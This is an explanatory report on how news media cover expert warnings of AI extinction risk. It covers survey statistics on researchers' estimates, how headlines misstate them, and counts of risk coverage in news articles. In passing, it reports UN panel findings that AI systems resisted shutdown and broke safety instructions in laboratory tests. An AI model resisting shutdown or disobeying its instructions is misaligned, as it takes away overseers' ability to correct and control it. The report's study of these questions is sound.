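# How News Media Report Expert Warnings About AI Risk and Handle Fringe Claims

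## What counts as an expert warning, and what counts as a fringe claim

For years, some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have warned that more advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, and a number of them think it could kill everyone. The warnings became regular news in 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These warnings appear in the same news feeds as invented stories about what AI systems have done, theories about secret plots, and accusations that the people giving the warnings belong to a cult or are trying to attract business. Sorting these claims requires a few terms.

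### What the researchers warn of

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild.

Researchers mostly describe two ways AI could lead to disaster. One is misuse, such as using AI to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. The other is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses that phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Extinction is the worst outcome of either, but a researcher can take both risks seriously without expecting it.

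In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price quotes several critics who responded to expert warnings in 2023. Some call the danger purely hypothetical. Others say that talking about it draws attention away from the harm AI does now, such as bias, fraud, misinformation and job loss. The editors of the journal *Nature* added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical study of the critics' case, reports that hardly any scholarly publications develop it systematically. The critics may still be right, but reporters will find their arguments more easily in opinion columns than in journals.

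People on both sides sometimes express their view as a p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster. This estimate isn't based on a measured frequency, as an insurer's estimate of the risk of a house fire is. A p(doom) of 10% indicates how worried someone is, and two people who give the same figure may have different disasters and dates in mind.

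### Forecasts, false stories and conspiracy theories

News stories about AI risk tend to run together three things that need different checks.

A contested forecast is an expert's judgement about what may happen, which other experts dispute. In July 2026 the United Nations (2026) published a statement by Bengio, as co-chair of its scientific panel on AI, that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. Because such a statement is about the future, reporters cannot check it against events, but they can check who is speaking, what reasons the speaker gives, and how many people with similar knowledge agree. The exact wording also matters, because "there is no guarantee against it" is a much weaker claim than "it will happen", and a headline writer can easily turn one into the other.

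A false or unsupported story is about something that has supposedly already happened. Usually it is about what an AI system did, which logs, documents or witnesses should be able to settle, but sometimes it is about what experts found. For example, the website Daily AI Bites announced in *THE ALARM BELLS ARE DEAFENING* (2026) that more than 100 AI experts had confirmed that we are "past the point of no return". The article was about the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a real report by experts that contains no such finding. The report concluded that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk, though they are improving in relevant areas.

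Most distortions are smaller than that. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes AI systems that violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and specifies that this happened in laboratory settings. The Kurdish outlet Rudaw (2026) opened its story with the finding that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, but didn't mention the laboratory in that opening. The core of it is accurate, but a reader could easily think this had happened with systems in ordinary use.

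A conspiracy theory explains events by a secret plot of powerful people, and its believers hold it without adequate evidence. The lack of evidence is part of the definition because real plots occur and reporters sometimes uncover them. The theory may be about AI, such as a claim that a hidden machine already gives a government its orders, or about the people who warn of AI, such as a claim that scientists and company heads met in private and agreed to invent the danger. *Nature*'s point about technology firms differs from this second claim because it concerns incentives, which can operate openly and without any agreement. A reporter can investigate it by looking at who lobbies for what.

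A fringe claim is one with neither support among relevant experts nor evidence that others can check. A lone employee with authentic documents is not making a fringe claim, even if the claim surprises every expert. A forecast that most experts reject is not fringe either, as long as a real minority of them hold it for reasons they can state.

The distinctions matter most when a single article contains all three, such as a professor's forecast, an invented anecdote to illustrate it and a quotation about a plot. Debunking the anecdote does not refute the forecast, nor does the professor's reputation make the anecdote more credible.

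### Hallin's three spheres

Journalists were sorting claims this way long before AI, mostly without saying so. The best-known account of how they do it comes from Daniel Hallin, a historian of journalism whose book *The Uncensored War* (1986) is about American coverage of Vietnam. Hallin was challenging the belief that the media had helped lose the war. In the interview *The Media and War*, Hallin says supporters of the war argued that America could have won if it had kept its political will, and that television had destroyed that will by showing the horror night after night.

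The press critic Jay Rosen explains Hallin's model in PressThink's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009) with a drawing of a doughnut. The hole is the sphere of consensus, where journalists assume that everyone agrees and feel no need to quote an opponent or stay neutral. The ring is the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes elections and parliamentary debates. Here journalists value balance above all and avoid declaring a winner. Outside the ring is the sphere of deviance, where journalists leave views unreported or report them while "exposing, condemning, or excluding" them. One of Hallin's examples is the Fairness Doctrine, a former American rule that required broadcasters to air contrasting political opinions but did not require them to give any time to Communists.

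Reporters would treat an AI story differently in each sphere. A reporter who writes that criminals use AI for fraud will not seek an opposing view. If the story is about whether AI could escape human control, the reporter will probably quote one scientist who is worried and one who isn't. The reporter will ignore an email claiming that a hidden machine runs the government, or use it in an article about strange beliefs.

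The model describes what journalists do but doesn't show that they do it well. Rosen's main example of failure is the run-up to the Iraq war, when in his view political reporters treated the case for invasion as consensus and its opponents as deviants. (Daniel Weintraub, a newspaper columnist, replied that this was flawed conventional wisdom.) Rosen thinks part of the trouble was that Washington reporters mistook agreement among political insiders for agreement across the country. Reporters could make a similar mistake about AI in either direction. A correspondent whose contacts all work at AI companies may come to regard extinction as an ordinary topic, and a colleague who has never met any of them may think it cranky, without either having learned anything about the risk itself.

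The borders also move, often without announcement, according to PressThink, as when a programme invites a guest it would not have had on before. Presidential candidates can make a subject legitimate just by talking about it. The press has less control over the borders than it did in 1986, because people who disagree with where it draws them can now find each other online. Hallin, replying to Rosen, accepted that the mass media had lost their central position, but doubted that online opinion was any closer to what the public thinks.

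### Drawing the line around science

Hallin's model doesn't explain where journalists get their idea of who is respectable. On scientific subjects, they get much of it from scientists, who have their own reasons for letting some people in and keeping others out. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) gave the name "boundary work" to scientists' efforts to describe science to the public in a way that excludes some other activity. Scientists do this to win authority and money, to deny these to rivals, or to keep politicians out of their research.

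One of Gieryn's cases is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured to the Victorian public and competed with the Church and the engineers for its esteem. Tyndall argued against the Church that science was empirical and practically useful, and against the engineers that it was theoretical and needed no practical use to justify it, any more than Homer's poetry did. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, because science has both sides and Tyndall picked the one that the occasion required.

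Another case is closer to the problem of fringe claims. Phrenologists held that they could read a person's character from the bumps on the skull, and the public in Edinburgh regarded them as real scientists until at least 1820. The city's anatomists set out to change that, objecting that the theory was too vague to test and that its supporters appealed to popular opinion instead of to experts. George Combe, the leading phrenologist, replied that the experts had made up their minds beforehand, and compared himself to Galileo. The anatomists won. Combe failed to get a university chair, and phrenologists could not use the lecture halls of the Edinburgh School of Arts.

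The anatomists had careers to protect, but they were also right that bumps on the skull don't reveal a person's character. So an interest in excluding someone is a reason to examine the argument for exclusion more closely, but not a reason to reject it. A comparison with Galileo carries even less weight, since anyone can make one. In the later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn examines disputes from phrenology to cold fusion and finds no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from everything else. This is a problem for the definition of a fringe claim given above, which depends on knowing who the relevant experts are.

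People disagree about who counts as an expert on AI risk. Some critics hold that many leading safety researchers are unqualified because they do not write code. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) contains the obvious retort that one can understand the danger of a pandemic without working in a laboratory. In 2023 the *Nature* editorial contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks, and a week later the *Washington Post* traced the worry to thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture". Price answers that "these are not fringe figures" and points to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom the BBC chose for its Reith Lectures in 2021. This is also boundary work, from the other side. Russell's standing is good evidence that the word "fringe" is wrong, but it is hardly any evidence about the size of the risk, and Price acknowledges that there are major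 figures on both sides.

### One report under different frames

After deciding that a warning is respectable, a journalist still has to choose what to put first. Framing means stressing some aspects of a subject over others, and so suggesting what the problem is and who is responsible for it.

The United Nations panel's report of July 2026 covers so much that two news stories could both be faithful to it and still give readers who saw only one of them different ideas of what its forty scientists were worried about. *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Business Standard, began with AI outpacing both science and government policy, so that nobody can guarantee it will not do catastrophic harm. The remedy for that problem is presumably some form of restraint. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits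 Will Depend on Governance* (2026) began with the great advances AI could bring in health, farming and education, which countries would not share equally unless governments invested. It presented the problem as inequality and the remedy as building more.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites Gilardi and colleagues, who propose four narratives in AI news: existential risk, immediate risks to society, a balanced view of risks, and "effective accelerationism", the view that AI should advance as fast as possible. It also cites a warning from Johnson and Verdicchio that people debating AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with the autonomy of the people who build and use them. The framing "AI resists shutdown" is an example, because it mentions only the machine.

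For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics, who complained that AI stories swing between threat and miracle cure. The interviews took place in 2020 and recorded what the academics believed about the stories, but did not include a count of the stories themselves.

### Why AI risk is hard to place

These tools quickly distinguish expert warnings from fringe claims on most subjects, including vaccines and the shape of the Earth. Claims about AI risk are harder to classify, for several reasons that make each other worse.

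Experts disagree about AI risk. Computer Weekly reported that contributors to an interim international safety report, commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, differed over how likely extreme risks such as loss of control were. False balance means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence strongly favors one, so a newsroom that wants to avoid it must first find out how strong the evidence is on each side.

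The evidence is also unusual, because the event has no precedent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes solid empirical evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but says the case for risks from future systems relies on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Price replies that risk managers often have to work with rough judgements. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the real figure at about 1 in 100.

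Price's principle is that the bigger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk from a technology that might end the species. Even at that rate, the expected toll among eight billion people would be 800 deaths. The standard objection is that this reasoning would let anyone stop anything by imagining a large enough catastrophe. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, and that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. This seems right as far as it goes and is a good argument for reporting the warnings. But we still have to decide who the experts are, and a low bar for taking a risk seriously is not a reason to think the disaster probable.

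Many of the best-informed people work for AI companies. Only a handful of firms have trained the most advanced models, as the United Nations panel observes, and developers keep much of what they know about their products private. An employee may have seen test results that no professor has seen, but may also gain if the public thinks the product is immensely powerful, or thinks it is safe. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, which reduces some of this conflict of interest but doesn't give them access to the companies' data.

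Sensational coverage has also done damage. The astronomer Martin Rees, quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), feared in 2013 that it would be hard to persuade a public used to end-of-the-world films that real catastrophes could happen. *AI Risk Skepticism* offers a plausible guess that AI researchers themselves developed a "Terminator-aversion" and dismissed the whole subject as Hollywood fiction.

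Finally, a claim can change spheres as evidence arrives. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* dismissed existential risk as fearmongering. By July 2026 loss-of-control risk assessment had its own heading in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Research on a danger does not establish that the danger is real, but it puts the topic well inside legitimate controversy. The evidence changes so quickly that even careful statements go out of date. The finding that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control appeared in February 2026 and drew on work published before December 2025. Five months later the United Nations panel wrote that there was growing evidence of AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) violating their instructions. The two findings are compatible, since an agent can disobey without escaping human control,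 but a reporter who quotes either should give its date.

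## What surveys of AI researchers found, and how the numbers are reported

A newsroom needs to know how many experts hold each view to give each side of a dispute its proper weight. The best count of expert views on extinction from AI comes from Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, and eight colleagues.

### The survey of 2,778 researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published the year before in one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). The team reached 18,459 people by email and offered each $50, and about 15% took part. The team described the topic in the invitation as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.

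The respondents do AI research, but few specialize in its dangers. Only 10.3% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their answers are good evidence of what the field thinks, but not of what specialists in catastrophic risk think.

Two kinds of question dealt with disaster. In the first, respondents assumed that someone will eventually build "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the second, respondents directly estimated the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment here covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control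 of their own affairs. The team gave each person one of three versions of this second question at random.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
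| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median is the middle answer when all answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The mean, or ordinary average, was higher, at 9% for the "extremely bad" outcome. For the general extinction question, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives a mean of 16.2%, also higher than the median. For extinction within 100 years, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4%.

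Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, yet its median in the third row of the table is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The difference is also smaller than it looks, because people like round numbers and many jump straight from 5% to 10%. If the share of a group answering 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%, the median can double from 5% to 10%.

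The same respondents gave other answers that would make much calmer stories. About 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of the 671 respondents asked about other people's concerns over future AI risks, 55% said those concerns were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Of the eleven worrying scenarios the survey listed, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

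### Ten answers and five headlines

Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities of a catastrophe: 0%, 0%, 0%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 80%. The fifth and sixth answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 150, so the mean is 15%. Four of the ten gave at least 10%.

| Measure | Result | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | AI experts put risk of catastrophe at 5% |
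| Mean | 15% | AI experts see 15% risk of catastrophe |
| Share giving at least 10% | 4 in 10 | Four in ten AI experts see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe |
| Share giving less than 10% | 6 in 10 | Most AI experts put risk of catastrophe below 10% |
| Share giving zero | 3 in 10 | Three in ten AI experts see no risk of catastrophe |

All five headlines fairly describe the same ten people. If the most worried person answered 20% instead of 80%, the mean would fall from 15% to 9%, but the median and all the shares would stay the same. A few very worried people can therefore raise the mean a lot, which may partly explain why two of the real questions had the same median but means of 9% and 16.2%.

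The wording of a threshold can also change the count. Four of the ten gave at least 10%, but only three gave more than 10%. Grace and colleagues are inconsistent about this, using "at least" in their abstract and "greater than" in a sentence in the body of the paper for nearly the same figures.

A sixth headline, "5% of AI experts expect catastrophe", would be false. Grace warned against this reading in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, a post about an earlier round of the survey. In the invented example, one person in ten thinks catastrophe is more likely than not. In the 2022 round, 9% of respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more, up from 3% in 2016.

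When the team released the 2023 results in January 2024, most headlines used the median. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) attributed that view to a majority of respondents, which is about right, since 58% had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, Felton (2024) wrote that "they put the odds at around five percent", which presents the median as an agreed estimate. Gizmodo reported a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but that wording matches the one question whose median was 10%. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* instead led with the forecasts of how fast AI would improve.

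### How "half of AI researchers" spread

The most quoted number came from a smaller survey. In the summer of 2022, Grace's team wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 48% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 25% gave it no chance. Only a random subset of respondents saw the direct questions about extinction. The question about extinction from losing control of AI went to 162 people, and their median answer was 10%.

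Half of any group is at or above its median, so one could say that half of these 162 people gave at least 10%. Tristan Harris, a well-known critic of technology companies, made this the main argument of a popular talk. His website carried the claim that "half of AI researchers believe there's a 10% or greater chance" of humans going extinct through their inability to control AI. The physicist Max Tegmark repeated the claim in *Time* but left out the part about control. By late May 2023, AI Impacts had listed nine press articles and interviews that cited the survey, five of them in the *New York Times*.

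A fact-check, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, dismissed the claim as a "factoid" and put the response rate at 4%, which is roughly 162 divided by 4,271. This is a mistake, because the team showed the question to only 162 of the 738 respondents, picked at random. The smaller sample makes the result less precise, by about eight points either way, but doesn't bias it toward worried researchers. A year later the team put the same question to a new, larger group, and 51% of 661 people gave at least 10%.

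The number was correct, but the sentence reporting it was misleading. "AI researchers" should have been "AI researchers who answered". The question also covered permanent disempowerment, which Harris and Tegmark left out, and it had the highest median of the available questions.

An accurately reported survey result can still be used to support too large a claim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, correctly reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if machines come to outperform humans at everything. It cites this as evidence of a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a significant threat. But 62% gave less than a 10% chance. A chance that low may still be a significant threat, but the respondents hardly agreed on its size.

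### Objections to the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints from several researchers soon after the January 2024 headlines, including some about who had answered the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation and guessed that other busy senior people would too, so that those who answered would be more junior.

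She was right that senior people replied less. Grace and colleagues found that authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as others to take part. But this made little difference to the result. Among these highly cited respondents, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among people with more than 20 years in their field, the share was slightly lower, at 48%.

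On the response rate, Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, that 15% is normal for a survey sent to so many people, and that a larger survey of AI researchers in 2025 had managed only 4%. This shows that her team did well by the standards of the trade, but not that the silent 85% agree with the rest. Self-selection can matter enormously. Kestin and Soares put a version of the extinction question to people who had come to a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and before the talk began the median answer was already in the band from 40% to 60%. (Their version also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.)

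Grace has a better reply, based on respondents who had discussed the subject a few times at most. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to sound an alarm, and their median was also 5%. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that enthusiasts for AI safety produced the result. It does less to rule out bias from the absence of researchers who disliked the topic. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined for that reason after reading the questions.

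Part of that effect has a rough upper limit. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. In the worst case, where all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome a probability of zero, the share giving it at least 10% would drop from 38% to about 32%, and the median would fall to just under 5%. The same calculation isn't possible for the much larger number who never opened the survey.

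Dietterich also objected that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. The objection is fair for the "extremely bad" question, but it doesn't apply to the three direct questions about extinction, which don't make that assumption and produced numbers at least as high. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in the survey and regretted it, objected that it never specified how extinction would happen. This seems right, and any p(doom) has the same weakness.

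Grace similarly concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, because the direct questions combine extinction with disempowerment. She cites some evidence that the fraction is low. Several respondents wrote comments about other kinds of disaster. Most of the January 2024 headlines were about human extinction, which may be the smaller part of what researchers had in mind.

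Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders who support work on existential risk. Grace answered that a lot of the money raised for the survey went to paying respondents, to reduce bias, and that such work is easy to fund without pleasing anyone. The team has published its questions and anonymized data, so readers can check the survey for themselves.

Other surveys have generally produced lower estimates. Grace and colleagues cite one from 2019 in which the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 2%. In a 2022 exercise, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, gave 0.38%. Reporters who have seen only the 5% figure are unlikely to realize that such accurate forecasters gave one less than a tenth as large. But the superforecasters earned their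 record on questions that resolved within a few years, and their accuracy may not carry over to a question about the end of the century.

### Newer evidence

No later survey has replaced the 2023 figures. Grace wrote in October 2025 that results from a 2024 round were coming soon. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 1,321 human answers from 2023 as a comparison for 241 AI models' answers to the extinction question. A journalist who reports what "AI researchers think" about extinction is therefore quoting opinions that are three years old, which is a long time in this field.

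The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more recent, but it is a review of evidence rather than a poll. According to Davila Montenegro's summary in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026), the report finds that experts differ widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI, and that much of the evidence needed to settle the question is missing. It presents the timing and nature of the risk as uncertain, but notes that preparation may have to start early anyway. The report supports the statement that experts disagree, but doesn't show how many hold each view. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, also reports disagreement over whether AI could rapidly improve itself and how dangerous that would be.

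The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts (AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists), superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026. 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public. Experts also gave an average 11% chance that by 2040 AI will rank with the rise of humans in importance, the top level of the survey's scale. A technology can be that important without being a disaster, and the published results include no probability of extinction.

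The panel's best-known forecast is easy to misreport. The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence will arrive before 2100, and 2050 as the median year if it does. The institute defined this as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. But the experts were actually predicting whether most members of the panel would one day agree that such a system exists. The institute itself has missed this distinction. When it launched the panel, it had to revise its report after readers found an error involving another question that asked people to predict a judgement.

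News stories often skip surveys and quote famous people instead. In September 2026, after the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed several people's estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's figure was 10–20%, with no date, although *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports it as covering the next three decades. Axios also quoted 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose estimates refer to things going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which includes disasters people would survive. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds an estimate of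 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Ranking these people from calm to alarmed would make little sense because their estimates cover different outcomes, periods and conditions.

Readers learn more about the arguments when a handful of experts explain their reasons, as five do in Snoswell and colleagues' article, but they learn very little about the balance of opinion. If 40% of a field were worried, a random sample of five would have a worried majority almost a third of the time.

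### What expert opinion can establish

The surveys show that some AI researchers worry about extinction, contrary to what people used to say. Grace argues that if none of them did, that would be a strong reason for reassurance. About a thousand published researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a one-in-ten chance, which is a substantial body of expert opinion even if the majority who did not reply are much calmer. A reporter who treats the worry as fringe is therefore making a factual error.

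The survey does not establish how likely extinction is. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and the survey did not ask them to defend their numbers. Grace and colleagues agree that the answers are not a reliable guide to the truth, and the best reason for thinking so is in their own data. They asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others nearly the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

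Forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress before. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade ahead of predictions. In spring 2026, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This record is a reason to distrust the dates forecasters give, though that doesn't mean they have underestimated the danger.

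Averaging many guesses can cancel out individual errors, which Grace and colleagues give as a reason not to dismiss the combined results. Averaging works best when people err in different directions. AI researchers read the same papers and hear the same arguments, so they may well share mistakes that surveying another thousand of them would not correct.

Journalists therefore have to represent mostly uncertainty within individual researchers. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one. A debate between one guest who is sure that AI will kill everyone and another who is sure that it can't would represent none of these respondents.

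## What counts of news articles show about AI risk coverage

The surveys give a rough idea of how AI researchers divide over the risk of extinction, but people disagree about whether the news gives readers the same picture. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, writes that many technologists complain in private about relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". He thinks the research points instead to coverage that follows the industry's lead and often accepts its claims at face value. Both sides can find numbers to support them, so it helps to know how researchers produce them.

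### How a content analysis works

Content analysis means systematically coding and counting what a sample of articles contains. The largest recent study of this kind on AI's harms is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024.

The team searched a database of online news for 41 keywords and found 1,218,058 articles. They kept only those from national news outlets with a suitable rating for political bias, which left 163,314, but their software could download just 42,853 of these. Most of the others were behind a paywall or no longer online, so the sample underrepresents newspapers that charge for access.

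The next step is a coding scheme, a list of categories with definitions that can be wider or narrower than the labels suggest. The team's "existential risks" category covered the end of the human race, loss of control leading to war, and AI that acts against human interests. They put chatbots that explain how to build biological weapons under "content safety", along with hate speech and pornography. So the existential category includes some disasters that people would survive and leaves out some of the misuse that worries researchers most.

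Two or more people then code the same items separately, to check that they understand the definitions in the same way. The percentage of items they agree on can be misleading, because two coders who each labelled 90% of articles "no existential risk" at random would still agree on 82% of them. Researchers therefore use statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two coders in the 27-country study scored 0.97 on 1,060 short summaries of harms, so they applied the scheme consistently, though another team might have drawn up a different one.

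Because 42,853 articles are too many to read closely, the team had GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, summarize the harms in each article and sort them into the categories. They then checked its sorting against the human coding. Two measures matter in this check: recall, the share of real cases that the model finds, and precision, the share of its finds that are real. If 100 articles mention extinction and a model flags 110, of which 70 are correct, its recall is 70% and its precision is about 64%. The total of 110 is close to the true count only because the 40 false alarms roughly offset the 30 misses.

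The real model did about that well on some categories. The researchers reported results only for the six of twelve categories where recall was at least 70%, and precision for a few categories was in the low to mid 60s (%). They judged about 15% of the model's labels plainly wrong and thought many of its other disagreements with the coders were defensible. The resulting percentages are accurate enough to show which topics are common and which are rare, but not to justify reporting them to two decimal places, as the researchers do.

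### How often existential risk appears

GPT-4o found at least one harm in 16,312 of the articles. An article could count toward several categories.

| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
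| Content safety | Abuse material, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

Articles about societal risks outnumbered those about existential risk seven to one. About 1,180 articles were about existential risk, which is 7.2% of the articles that mention some harm and less than 3% of all the AI articles in the sample. Counting articles can't show whether that is too much or too little coverage, because that depends on how big the risk is.

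The share of articles about harms that mentioned existential risk was fairly similar around the world. It was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lower in North America, at 6.7%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about harms, and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%. The figure for right-leaning outlets in Oceania was 23.1%, but the sample included so few of them that this may mean very little. The outlets with the least political bias reported less on nearly every kind of risk. Allaham and colleagues call the strongly left- and right-leaning outlets "fringe media", but the label describes their politics and doesn't imply that their stories about AI are fringe claims.

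Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made a second count with a different scheme in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They examined 12,385 articles about AI's harms from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, covering the same months. They took their seven categories from a repository of AI risks compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). With these categories, GPT-4o scored 0.90 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.60 in the 27-country study.

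But the MIT scheme has no separate category for existential risk. Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with chatbots with weak safeguards. That category appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. Treating this figure as a measure of extinction coverage would put that coverage at about three times the level the other study suggests.

National priorities differed more clearly in this study. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles but 25.1% of Israeli ones. Malicious use of AI was most prominent in Australia (38.6%) and least prominent in the United States (31.1%). The researchers suggest that South Africa's concern with social justice may explain part of the pattern, though they don't claim expertise in every country.

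They compared left and right only in the United States, using 7,893 articles from 69 outlets.

| Kind of risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning outlets because the two sides used the category for different complaints, a difference that a count of categories alone would not show. Right-leaning outlets objected to chatbots that were "skewed against conservatives" and to an image generator that portrayed America's founding fathers as people of color. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that rejected applicants of color and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman, Porcha Woodruff, after a facial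 recognition error.

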